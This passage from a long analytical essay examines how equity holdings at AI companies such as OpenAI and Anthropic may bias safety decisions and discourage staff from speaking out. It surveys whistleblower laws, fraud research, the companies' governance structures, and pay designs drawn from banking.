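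Knowing when people sold their shares would also help to show whether equity had kept them quiet. Suppose that in January an employee told her manager the tests were inadequate, in June she sold her shares, and in July she criticised the company publicly. She already held this belief in January, so her shares could hardly have changed it, but they may have delayed her saying it publicly. If most critics followed this pattern, outsiders would have good reason to think that many current employees were waiting to sell.

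People who leave can also stay silent because they fear being accused of misusing information. The day before Robinson's essay, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that three safety researchers had left OpenAI. The company said it had ended their employment because they mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. Joshua Achiam, who had been OpenAI's chief futurist until July, replied that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that the kind of information involved mattered a great deal. 爱范儿 quoted both statements, and neither shows whether the three were trying to warn anyone. Colleagues who don't know the details may conclude that sharing information about safety is dangerous.

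### Whether worried staff should leave

On 8 October 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, called on people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He argues in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that safety teams haven't slowed the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of releasing the next model.

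He admits he was slow to see the danger himself. For years he played down the arguments of worried colleagues, "believing what I needed to believe" so he could continue the work he loved. He told himself that the risks were remote and that other people would find solutions in time. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 changed his mind.

His account describes wishful thinking in someone who worked mainly at a university. His motive was attachment to his work and reputation, so an academic post doesn't protect a researcher from this bias. But he was recalling his beliefs years later, in an essay written to persuade others. Someone who has changed his mind about a danger may be too quick to call his old opinion self-deception, when the evidence at the time was simply weaker.

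Bengio accepts that there are good reasons to stay. People inside a company have far more information and resources than outsiders, and can use them to improve how it behaves. If everyone who is worried leaves, people who aren't worried will decide whether to release the next model.

How much a safety researcher achieves by staying depends on who would replace her. If she would stop one dangerous release in ten years and her likely replacement would stop the same one, her staying makes little difference, and she might do more good elsewhere. If her replacement would approve it, leaving could be a terrible mistake.

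Nobody can measure well how much a company needs a particular employee, so wishful thinking is easy. Someone with $40 million in unvested shares has a strong motive to believe that the company needs her. Yoshua Bengio has a motive to believe that it doesn't, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safer AI, and says it lacks time and people. He says the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it.

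Fatalism can also keep people in their jobs. Coxon told *Time*, in a passage Bengio quotes, that many of his colleagues had accepted that the race would continue and thought all they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. Their view matches the theoretical model in which one company's restraint achieves nothing because a rival will launch anyway. This reason to stay would apply equally to someone with no shares.

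Company leaders Altman and Amodei both spoke to the United Nations Security Council shortly before the essay appeared. Bengio describes their speeches as very similar to his own, but he thinks their actions contradict their words. They were free to warn about the danger publicly, so if their companies' value affects them, it may affect their decisions more than their statements.

### What whistleblower laws cover

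An employee who sees something dangerous can also report it and stay in her job. Whether the law protects her depends on where she works, what she reports and whom she tells.

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| US securities laws | People who report to the SEC, and staff of listed companies who report internally | Possible violations of securities law, such as lying to investors |
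| California's SB 53 | AI company employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill in the US Congress) | Employees and contractors who work on AI | Security flaws, breaches of federal law, and failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
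| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, contractors and shareholders | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly addresses the complaint in the right-to-warn letter, because it lets employees report a danger even if their company has broken no law. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so it covers disasters far smaller than extinction. Companies that train the most powerful models can't punish covered employees for reporting such a risk, or use contracts to stop them. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give each person who reports through it monthly updates on their response.

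If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This demanding standard should make companies more careful about punishing employees who report problems.

But this protection applies only when an employee reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to deal with the problem. It doesn't cover telling a journalist or posting on X. It would probably not have covered Coxon, because he trained models rather than assessing their risks and took his warning straight to the public. SB 53 itself also doesn't prohibit a company from asking its staff never to criticise it in public.

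The European rules go further on public warnings. A worker can go to the press if she has reasonable grounds to think the public is in imminent danger, or if she has already reported the problem and nobody has acted. Since August 2026 the directive has explicitly covered the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. But a researcher in San Francisco might struggle to use these rights against an American employer.

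Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would let workers who suffered retaliation seek their jobs back and twice their lost pay, and no contract could take those rights away. The bill's value to someone at a company like Anthropic would depend heavily on whether courts counted unvested shares as lost pay.

None of these laws would help a person who gives up unvested shares by resigning. They protect people from punishment, and companies don't usually see this loss as a punishment, since everyone who leaves early forfeits unvested shares. Even a strict law against retaliation could therefore leave staff with almost the same financial reason to stay.

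Rewards could make up for some of what a whistleblower loses. When a whistleblower's information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower 10–30% of the money, which would be $1–3 million for a $10 million penalty. If an Anthropic employee held the average $43.9 million in shares and options and her report lowered their value by 5%, she would lose about $2.2 million, which the reward might roughly cover.

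The SEC pays whistleblowers only for reporting violations of securities law, and training a dangerous model isn't one. An employee might have a case if the company had lied to investors about the model's safety tests. Anthropic's stock market listing gives its staff somewhat better protection, because US law also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud to a supervisor.

### Stock options and corporate fraud

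Economists have much more data on fraud than on AI safety. In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal studied US companies that had misreported their finances. These companies granted more stock options to ordinary employees while they were misreporting than in other years, and more than similar companies did. The misreporting companies that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblower accusations.

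Stock options give employees a strong reason to keep quiet about false accounts. Suppose false profits have raised a company's share price to $60, and the truth would lower it to $45. An employee with options to buy 5,000 shares at $50 has a gain of $50,000, which would disappear if the truth came out. A colleague with 5,000 ordinary shares would lose a quarter of their value.

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal interpret the pattern as a sign that managers use options to discourage whistleblowing. But managers didn't grant the options at random. A company that inflates its profits may grant more options because it is hiring quickly, or because options are an attractive way to pay people while its share price is high. Employees at companies that granted more options may also have been more loyal, or known less about the fraud. The study is still the closest evidence on whether equity keeps ordinary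 staff quiet, and its results are what one would expect if it does.

AI companies give people equity mainly to recruit and keep them, but that equity could still discourage a safety tester from raising the alarm.

The study is about whether employees spoke up and doesn't measure what they believed. Some may have known that the accounts were false and said nothing, while others may have persuaded themselves that the accounting was aggressive but legal. A reward for reporting would tempt the first group to come forward but not the second, who would think there was nothing to report.

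In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases uncovered by people outside management, employees exposed 17%, the companies' auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. People who work at a company often know about misconduct long before outsiders do.

Exposing it usually harmed their careers. Of the employees the study could identify by name, 82% said the company had dismissed them, pressured them to quit or significantly changed their duties. This figure may overstate the general danger of reporting, since people who report quietly and keep their jobs are seldom named. It still helps explain why the current OpenAI employees wanted to sign the right-to-warn letter anonymously.

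Money also seemed to encourage people to speak. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15–30% of the money it recovers. These rewards are most relevant in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the study, compared with 14% of those in other industries. The rewards may not explain the whole difference, because healthcare fraud may also be easier for ordinary staff to notice. A nurse, for example, can see that a patient never received the treatment on the bill.

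### How many people stay silent

The cases of Kokotajlo and Coxon show that some people will give up or risk a great deal of money to leave or speak out, but not how many others stay quiet because of the money. If ten employees criticise their company in a year, they might be the only ten who are worried, or hundreds of others might speak out too if they had nothing to lose.

Fraud researchers face the same problem, because they see only the frauds that someone uncovers. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated how much fraud stays hidden by studying companies that had been audited by Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002 after the scandal at its client Enron. These companies had to find new auditors, and investors and journalists examined them unusually closely. If they had been no more dishonest than other companies beforehand,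 any extra fraud found among them would show how much normally goes undetected. The researchers estimated that only about a third of frauds come to light.

There is no comparable estimate for AI companies, and no reason to assume that a third of worried employees speak out. The nearest equivalent to Andersen's collapse was OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to release former staff from their agreements, which removed the same obstacle for many people at once. Within two weeks, seven former employees signed the right-to-warn letter, two of them anonymously. At least seven people therefore had something to say, but this doesn't show how many the agreements had silenced, because some of the seven, including Kokotajlo, were already speaking out or might have done so anyway.

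Others may have had nothing critical to say or kept quiet because they still owned OpenAI units and hoped to work in the industry. An anonymous survey could ask former staff whether they had wanted to criticise the company in public, whether they did so, and what they owned at the time. If people with large holdings reported withholding more criticism than equally worried people who had sold, the difference would give the first rough estimate of how much equity discourages former staff from speaking out.

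## How AI companies have tried to limit the conflict

AI companies have long known that their owners' interests could conflict with safety. OpenAI once capped what its investors could earn. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have given power over the company to people who own no shares in it, and Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their shares.

In the calculation with the slow and fast paths, the shareholder accepted extra risk only because speed increased the value of her equity. These arrangements can make her more careful by reducing that gain, or they can give the decision to someone who wouldn't share in it, but none of them increases what anyone would lose in a catastrophe.

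### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company that could accept investors' money but capped the profit that investors and staff could receive. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. Any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

Suppose an investor put in $10 million and, without a cap, his stake would be worth $1 billion on the slow path and $3 billion on the fast one. With the cap he gets $1 billion either way, so he has no financial reason to accept any added risk. But if the stake would be worth $200 million on the slow path and $400 million on the fast one, the cap never applies and he still makes twice as much on the fast path. The cap could therefore restrain investors only once OpenAI had succeeded enormously. That might also be when its AI was most dangerous, but the cap would have done little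 to slow the race before then.

*The Economist* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed the caps to rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would double in about four years and reach about 600 times in ten.

In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the caps and gave its investors and staff ordinary shares. It turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove every director, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

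Investors now gain from every rise in OpenAI's value, however large, and so does the foundation. If the foundation still owns 26%, each 1% rise in the share price adds about $2.2 billion to its wealth at the August 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Under the old system, the foundation would also have gained, but only if profits exceeded the caps, which might never have happened.

### Directors and executives without shares

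OpenAI's 2019 rules allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold a financial stake, and barred those directors from voting on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told the US Senate in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. The company later said his only interest was indirect, through a fund that had made a small investment.

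Altman could still gain from OpenAI's growth in other ways. He was a large shareholder in Reddit, which agreed in 2024 to supply OpenAI with data. Leading the world's best-known AI company also brings fame and influence, which, like shares, would be worth nothing after a catastrophe. OpenAI moved fast under a chief executive with almost no stake in it, so removing a chief executive's shares isn't enough to make a company move slowly, although an owner might have pushed OpenAI to go even faster.

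On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The independent directors owned no OpenAI equity. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. Investors had been preparing to buy employees' equity, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. Four days later OpenAI reinstated him, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

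Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review found the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. We also can't tell how much the equity influenced the staff, who may have signed out of loyalty to Altman or because their colleagues were signing. Still, the directors had the legal power to remove him but couldn't keep him out, partly because they needed the cooperation of people who had money at stake.

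Under an agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI has since given a safety committee within the foundation the power to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano is also a director of the foundation and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

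Many of the foundation's other directors sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that with this overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She thinks the agreement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she says outsiders can't easily judge how well the system works, because OpenAI doesn't have to publish much about it.

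Before the committee decides, an internal group assesses each model, and then Altman or someone he designates judges whether it is safe enough to release. The committee would have to overrule that judgment to stop the release.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic lets an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elect four of its seven directors. The trust has five seats and owns a single special share, which carries this voting power but no claim on the company's profits. Under the original design, the number of directors the trust could elect grew over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

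The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted them to be independent enough to balance the public's interests with those of its shareholders. In late October 2026 there were four:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity and chairs the trust
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve
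- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

When Anthropic announced an earlier appointment, it wrote that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Trustees serve one-year terms. If Anthropic pays them a fixed fee, the fee won't rise with the share price, but a trustee who wants to keep receiving it has a reason not to annoy anyone who influences reappointments. The founders helped to select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that their involvement could help preserve Anthropic's mission or could cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

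### What the trustees can block

The trustees have no authority over strategy or day-to-day management, according to the prospectus, cited in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They influence a release mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a blogger's guide to the company's legal documents, says Anthropic must tell the trustees in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This gives them time to object through the directors they elected.

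Anthropic's risk reports assess the dangers of its models. Normally the chief executive and another senior officer decide whether a report is adequate and whether the plans based on it can go ahead. But when the case for proceeding relies heavily on the claim that other companies' AI already makes much of the risk unavoidable, the board and the trust must both approve the report, according to Rohan Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*.

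This rule gives people without shares a say in judging an argument that shareholders have a strong motive to believe. In Tan's model of a race, a company launches no matter how bad the catastrophe would be, because a rival will launch anyway. A founder with $20 billion in shares might accept that argument too easily.

However, the company's leaders don't need the trustees' approval if they conclude that a model is safe regardless of what rivals do. If wishful thinking has lowered their estimate of the danger, they may see no reason to rely on the argument about rivals, in which case the report won't go to the trust.

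The rule against owning shares applies to the trustees but not automatically to the directors they elect, so a director with a large holding could have the same motive as any other shareholder.

### What changed when Anthropic listed

Before the listing, holders of common stock elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares elected one. The founders now control the votes for these three seats through another special share. Like the trust's share, it has no claim on profits. Anthropic told investors that the founders' share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many new shares the company issues.

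The founders can therefore keep control even as they give their wealth away. Each could donate 98% of their shares and keep the same say over the special share, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it.

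This arrangement makes it hard for outside investors to force a faster release by voting. They can still sell their shares, which would lower the price and make the founders and staff poorer. The arrangement also protects the founders from shareholders who might want them to be more careful.

The listing led Anthropic to disclose more about the trust. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that Anthropic had not disclosed the trust's terms. Four days later, the company filed the trust agreement with its prospectus.

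Under the agreement, outside shareholders can sue over a breach of the trust's rules only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year, and they must keep holding them throughout the lawsuit. At Anthropic's valuation, a stake that size would cost tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders' company can enforce the rules without meeting this threshold.

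The trust can also be dissolved, which NPR reported would require the consent of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor, warned that in a dispute over whether to delay a model, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" and take away the trust's control.

The people most able to remove the trust are among those with the most to gain from a higher share price. Any one of the seven founders could refuse, which protects the trust. But the trustees might avoid a confrontation they expected to lose.

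### The trust's critics and Anthropic's reply

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks designed for good governance and not for AI safety. Bernanke knows a great deal about financial crises, but he would need help to judge whether a model had deceived its testers. Anthropic could appoint more AI specialists, but many of the best-informed people work for AI companies or own shares in them. Such a person might have to give up a fortune to become a trustee without a financial stake.

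*Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) relates what three people told *The Verge* about Anthropic's trust. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said he did not have strong hopes for the trust after the listing, because the trustees don't make day-to-day decisions. A former employee doubted that the trust has any meaningful power. The law professor Ann Lipton said that whatever the founders and trustees want, the real constraint is that Anthropic needs money.

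Anthropic argues in its prospectus, quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei answered the worry about commercial pressure by saying the offering had put the company in a stronger financial position, which "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing".

Anthropic's accounts partly support him. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company had $131 billion on hand even before the offering. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, boards should test whether their companies could afford a 90-day delay. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months. If a delay stopped that growth for one quarter, the company would lose about $7.6 billion in revenue. It could afford this easily, although it has committed to spending roughly $800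 billion on computing power.

Shareholders could lose much more than the company would. If the delay lowered the share price by 5%, they would lose about $64 billion at the lower of the two valuations reported after the first day of trading. Enough cash makes a delay possible, but it doesn't reduce how much the people making the decision would gain by choosing speed.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors can put safety ahead of profit without breaching their legal duties. But experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, ABC News, 2026). A director who believes that faster AI development will cure diseases could approve a risky release and feel that he was serving the public.

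### Pledges to give shares away

The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they still have a reason to want a high share price. If a founder plans to give a million shares to a hospital charity, the charity gets $83 million at $83 a share and $166 million if the price doubles.

Planning to give wealth away may make a founder care more about the share price. A founder who spends everything on himself soon runs out of things he wants, but a donor can keep finding sick people to treat. Great wealth is therefore less likely to make people cautious if they plan to give it away.

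Matching gifts can give employees even more reason to want the share price to rise. According to one Anthropic employee, the company adds three dollars for every dollar that relatively early employees give, on up to half of their equity. Later employees get one dollar for each dollar, on up to a quarter. Suppose an early employee owns $40 million in shares and pledges half. She keeps $20 million, and charities receive her other $20 million plus $60 million from the company. If the match is also in shares, a 10% rise in the price adds $2 million to her own wealth and $8 million to the charities'. Without the pledge, she would have gained $4 million and the charities nothing. If she values a dollar for charity as much as a dollar for herself, the pledge makes the rise worth two and a half times as much to her.

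On the other hand, someone who gives away millions probably cares about other people, who would all die in an extinction. Generous people should therefore be very reluctant to risk extinction if they see the danger clearly. But a donor who funds AI safety research has a motive to underestimate the danger, because a successful launch would pay for more research.

In an online discussion, the same employee defended keeping their Anthropic equity. They had made a legally binding pledge to give half of it to charity, which they said had been an easy decision, and they expected to donate most of the rest. They didn't notice the equity's value influencing them when they argued internally for something that would cost the company money.

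Another participant replied that people aren't aware of everything that affects their decisions, which fits Moore, Tetlock and colleagues' theory of "moral seduction". The employee accepted that outsiders had reason to be sceptical, but thought that social life and a secure, prestigious job caused far more bias than shares did. The employee suggested that living in Berkeley or San Francisco might shape someone's views on AI ten times as much as owning shares did.

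The employee also argued that giving up the shares would hardly change the incentive. Colleagues own far more equity and plan to give much of it to similar causes, so the employee would still have 99% as much charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed without any shares.

If that's right, people outside the company can share this interest. Someone who runs a charity that hopes for donations from Anthropic's staff also has a reason to want the share price to rise, even if they have never worked there.

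### How gifts spread the interest to safety charities

Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's seven founders own about 240 million shares each. At $83 a share, the 80% they have pledged is worth about $112 billion. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would amount to about $1.1 billion. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the same price, into a Public Benefit Fund.

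A charity can reduce its exposure by selling donated shares as soon as it gets them. But it may still hope for another gift next year, and the size of that gift will depend on the share price.

Donations from Anthropic's staff could affect what a charity says if its director tones down a report criticising the company to avoid offending donors. They could affect what she believes if she comes to think that a company with such generous staff must be careful with its models. They could also have a large effect through selection, even if no director changes her mind or her words. Donors tend to support people whose judgment they trust, so groups that approve of building advanced AI carefully might grow quickly while groups that want to stop it remain small. After a few years, most professional safety researchers could hold views that Anthropic's staff find reasonable.

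Turning the money down would avoid the conflict but leave less for work that might reduce the danger. Charities with many unrelated donors can more easily do without one of them.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes the narrower change of paying cash to the staff who decide whether a model is safe to build and release. These staff usually receive much of their pay in equity, so they could lose huge sums if they warn of a danger and the company stops releasing models, a loss that cash pay would prevent.

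The proposal to pay evaluators in cash instead of shares would remove what they gain when the company moves faster, and with it their financial reason to accept added risk. It wouldn't make them any more afraid of a catastrophe, because cash would be just as worthless as shares after one.

Some readers objected that companies couldn't afford to replace equity with cash. One estimated that leading AI companies paid mid-level researchers and engineers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity, so switching 1,000 of them to cash would cost about $600 million a year. But few of those employees evaluate risks, and by the same estimate, switching 50 evaluators would cost about $28 million a year. Another reader pointed out that a successful company can sell some shares to raise the cash.

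Recruitment may be a harder problem. Shares worth $500,000 at $2.91 each would have been worth about $14 million at Anthropic's offer price. An evaluator who took cash instead would have seen colleagues become multimillionaires and might have asked to move to another team. Cash pay could also change who applies. It would appeal most to people who think the shares are overpriced or a catastrophe is likely, just as equity appeals most to optimists.

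Another reply was that equity makes a warning more believable, because the evaluator loses money by giving it. But equity also makes her silence less reassuring, because she has a financial reason not to warn. Suppose one in ten new models is dangerous. An evaluator paid in cash issues warnings for 90% of the dangerous models and, by mistake, for 10% of the safe ones. An evaluator with equity issues them for 50% of the dangerous models and 1% of the safe ones. About 85% of the warnings from the evaluator with equity are correct, compared with 50% from the one paid in cash. However, about 5% of the models she doesn't warn about are dangerous, compared with about 1% for the evaluator paid in cash.

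| Evaluator's pay | Chance that a model is dangerous if she warns | Chance that it is dangerous if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 50% | 1.2% |
| Equity | 85% | 5.3% |

Colleagues should take the second evaluator's warnings more seriously, but a model she approves is more than four times as likely to be dangerous as one the first evaluator approves. Since companies release the models that evaluators approve, paying evaluators in cash seems better here, unless false alarms do a lot of harm or managers ignore warnings from people with no financial stake.

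Whether owning shares makes a warning more convincing also depends on the audience. An employee may persuade her colleagues better if she can tell them that a delay will cost her money too. Outsiders often can't tell what is in a company's interest, and many dismiss warnings about extinction as marketing even when the speaker owns shares. A speaker without shares is probably more convincing to them.

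Separate pay might also isolate evaluators. Other staff may resent a decision that costs everyone money if they see the evaluators as a rival group, and may accept it more readily if they see them as part of the company. A critic replied that a company's response to a risk estimate shouldn't depend on whether people like the person who made it, and that the company should decide in advance what it will do at each level of risk. The reader who had raised the objection agreed with this ideal but doubted that real companies work that way, and still favoured paying evaluators in cash.

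One reader suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI proved safe and hugely beneficial. This wouldn't change anyone's incentives around the risk of extinction, because ordinary shares already pay nothing if humanity goes extinct. It could help with smaller disasters if evaluators lost their reward when an accident killed people but left the company in business.

Paying evaluators in cash also doesn't change who makes the final decision. Anthropic's chief executive, who has more than $20 billion in shares, helps decide whether a risk report is good enough. Evaluators without shares might give him a more accurate estimate, but he would still have to act on it.

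### Conflict rules for outside evaluators

Companies also let outsiders test their models. METR, a nonprofit in California that measures what AI systems can do on their own, says it hasn't accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some have given it free access to models and computing credits. This policy covers the organisation's income but not what individual evaluators own, so someone who joined from an AI company might still have millions of dollars in vested shares.

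The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so the civil service code applies to its officials. They must declare any shares they or their close family members hold that their work could make more valuable, and must follow instructions to sell or manage them. The code doesn't ban AI shares outright, so the department has to judge each case.

US law is stricter, and it can be a crime for federal employees to take part in a decision that would affect their own finances or those of their spouse or minor children. This law covers staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government. It exempts up to $15,000 in a listed company's shares, or about 130 Anthropic shares at $114 each, but doesn't exempt shares in private companies such as OpenAI.

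The US law also covers an employee who is negotiating for a job with a company that her decision would affect. This addresses part of the problem that researchers found among credit-rating analysts. But the law doesn't cover an evaluator who hopes to work for OpenAI in two years, because she isn't negotiating yet.

Evaluators can also become attached to the people whose work they judge. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic intends to let outside evaluators work inside the company. These evaluators should learn much more than they could from a few weeks of testing, but they will also eat lunch with the staff and often hear their side of arguments. In the experiments on auditors, affiliation alone was enough to bias people's judgments.

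Even an evaluator who owns no shares can depend on a company for access to its next model. Unless the law gives evaluators a right to test new models, the company could stop inviting those whose reports delay its launches.

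## Pay designs from finance and insurance

Paying evaluators in cash removes a reward for speed. After the 2008 financial crisis, banks and their regulators went further and tried to make staff lose money when the risks they took turned out badly. Before the crisis, a trader could keep a bonus paid on profits that turned into losses two years later.

### Delayed bonuses and clawbacks

The simplest remedy is to delay part of a banker's bonus so that the bank can cancel it if problems appear. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) sets the current rule for bank staff who can expose their employer to serious losses. The bank must defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that, for at least four years. It must also pay at least half the bonus in shares or similar instruments.

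Someone with a £1 million bonus would therefore receive £532,000 at the start and £468,000 in yearly payments of perhaps £117,000. If a serious failure was discovered after two of those payments, the bank could still cancel the remaining £234,000.

Until October 2025 the most senior managers had to wait seven years. The regulators shortened the delay partly to help British banks compete for staff with banks abroad. Their own analysis found that less than half of the bad outcomes from risky decisions came to light within three years and 70% within four, so the other 30% appear too late for the rule to cover.

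Delaying pay can also weaken good incentives. The Indian loan officers checked applications less carefully when their bonuses were delayed by three months.

A clawback takes back pay already awarded when harm later comes to light. Since 2023, companies listed on US exchanges, which now include Anthropic, have had to recover executive pay based on financial results they later had to correct. The rule covers the previous three years and applies even if the executive did nothing wrong. But it doesn't cover shares that vest based only on time, and a dangerous accident wouldn't trigger it if the company's accounts were accurate.

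Taking pay away can be slow even when the courts are working normally. In March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to rescue a rival bank, Credit Suisse, and ordered Credit Suisse to cancel about $17 billion of AT1 bonds. A regulator can wipe out bonds of this type when a bank is failing. Credit Suisse had paid some staff in awards tied to these bonds, including 5,000 people in 2021. Awards worth 360 million Swiss francs fell to zero, according to finews.asia's *Credit Suisse Erases AT1-Linked Employee Bonuses*.

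The bank had argued that the staff awards should not be cancelled because other companies had granted them, but it dropped its appeal (finews.asia, *Credit Suisse Will Not Appeal AT1 Write-Down*). In October 2025 a court overturned the cancellation of the bonds themselves. The regulator said it would appeal (Martino, Perotti and Vos, *The Swiss Job Undone*), and the case was still open a year later (Bilanz, *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni*, 2026).

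The Swiss government separately cut or cancelled the bonuses of Credit Suisse's top three levels of management. The Swiss Federal Administrative Court first ruled this unlawful, because the law allowed only temporary measures while the bank was receiving state aid (*Press release regarding judgment B-3655/2023*). Switzerland's highest court reversed that ruling in October 2026 (*Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut*, 2026). It took more than three years to settle whether the government could withhold the money.

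### Inside debt

Credit Suisse's bond awards were a type of inside debt, which is pay that gives an employee a claim on the firm, such as a pension or bond, that loses value if the firm fails. Shareholders' gains from a successful gamble have no limit, but someone owed a fixed pension gains nothing extra and may lose the pension if the company goes bankrupt.

Suppose a bank has 90 of debt and 10 of shares, and a gamble would raise the value of the shares by 5 but lower the value of the debt by 8. An executive with shares worth 1 would gain 0.5. If the bank also owed her a pension of 9, which lost value at the same rate as the rest of its debt, she would lose 0.8 on the pension. She would be 0.3 worse off overall and should refuse the gamble.

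Sundaram and Yermack (2005), in *Pay Me Later*, found early evidence that chief executives with a lot of inside debt ran their companies more cautiously. Bennett, Güntay and Unal (2010), in *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis*, looked for a similar pattern in the 2008 crisis. They compared 371 US banks by their chief executives' ratio of inside debt to equity (shares and options) at the end of 2006. Two years later, the average bank had an estimated 3.2% chance of defaulting within a year. The chance was about 1 percentage point lower where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. Banks with higher ratios were also less likely to fail between 2007 and 2011.

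Van Bekkum (2016), in *Inside Debt and Bank Risk*, found a similar pattern among chief executives and finance chiefs at 319 US banks. Banks whose leaders had little inside debt lost more of their market value in the crisis but had gained more before it. An investor looking only at share prices in 2006 would have preferred the banks that turned out to be more dangerous.

Both studies cover the same crisis in the same country, so the second is weaker confirmation than it seems. Neither study assigned pay at random. Cautious banks may have hired cautious people and given them large pensions, or cautious people may have been more willing to accept such pay. Bennett and colleagues tried to rule out these explanations by using differences in inside debt due to the executive's age and the local income tax rate. The link remained, but older executives may be more cautious for reasons unrelated to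 their pensions.

A more basic objection is that inside debt should make an executive careful only if she would lose it when the bank's other creditors lose their money. Jackson and Honigsberg (2016) checked this using data on the retirement pay of thousands of US executives. More than a third had retirement pay held entirely in their company's own shares, according to an early summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Hidden Nature of Executive Retirement Pay* (2014). Over 20% of executives received all their retirement pay in the year they left, and the median executive received it all within three years. Riskier companies tended to pay faster.

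If much of the pay that researchers counted as debt was shares, or cash that the executive would soon collect, it can't have worked quite as the theory says. Selection is then a more likely explanation for at least part of the difference between the banks.

Inside debt would also have to be very large to matter to an AI founder. The chief executives in Bennett and colleagues' study had an average of $0.37 in inside debt for every dollar in shares and options. A founder with $20 billion in shares would need a pension worth $7.4 billion to match that ratio.

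### Penalties that nobody can collect

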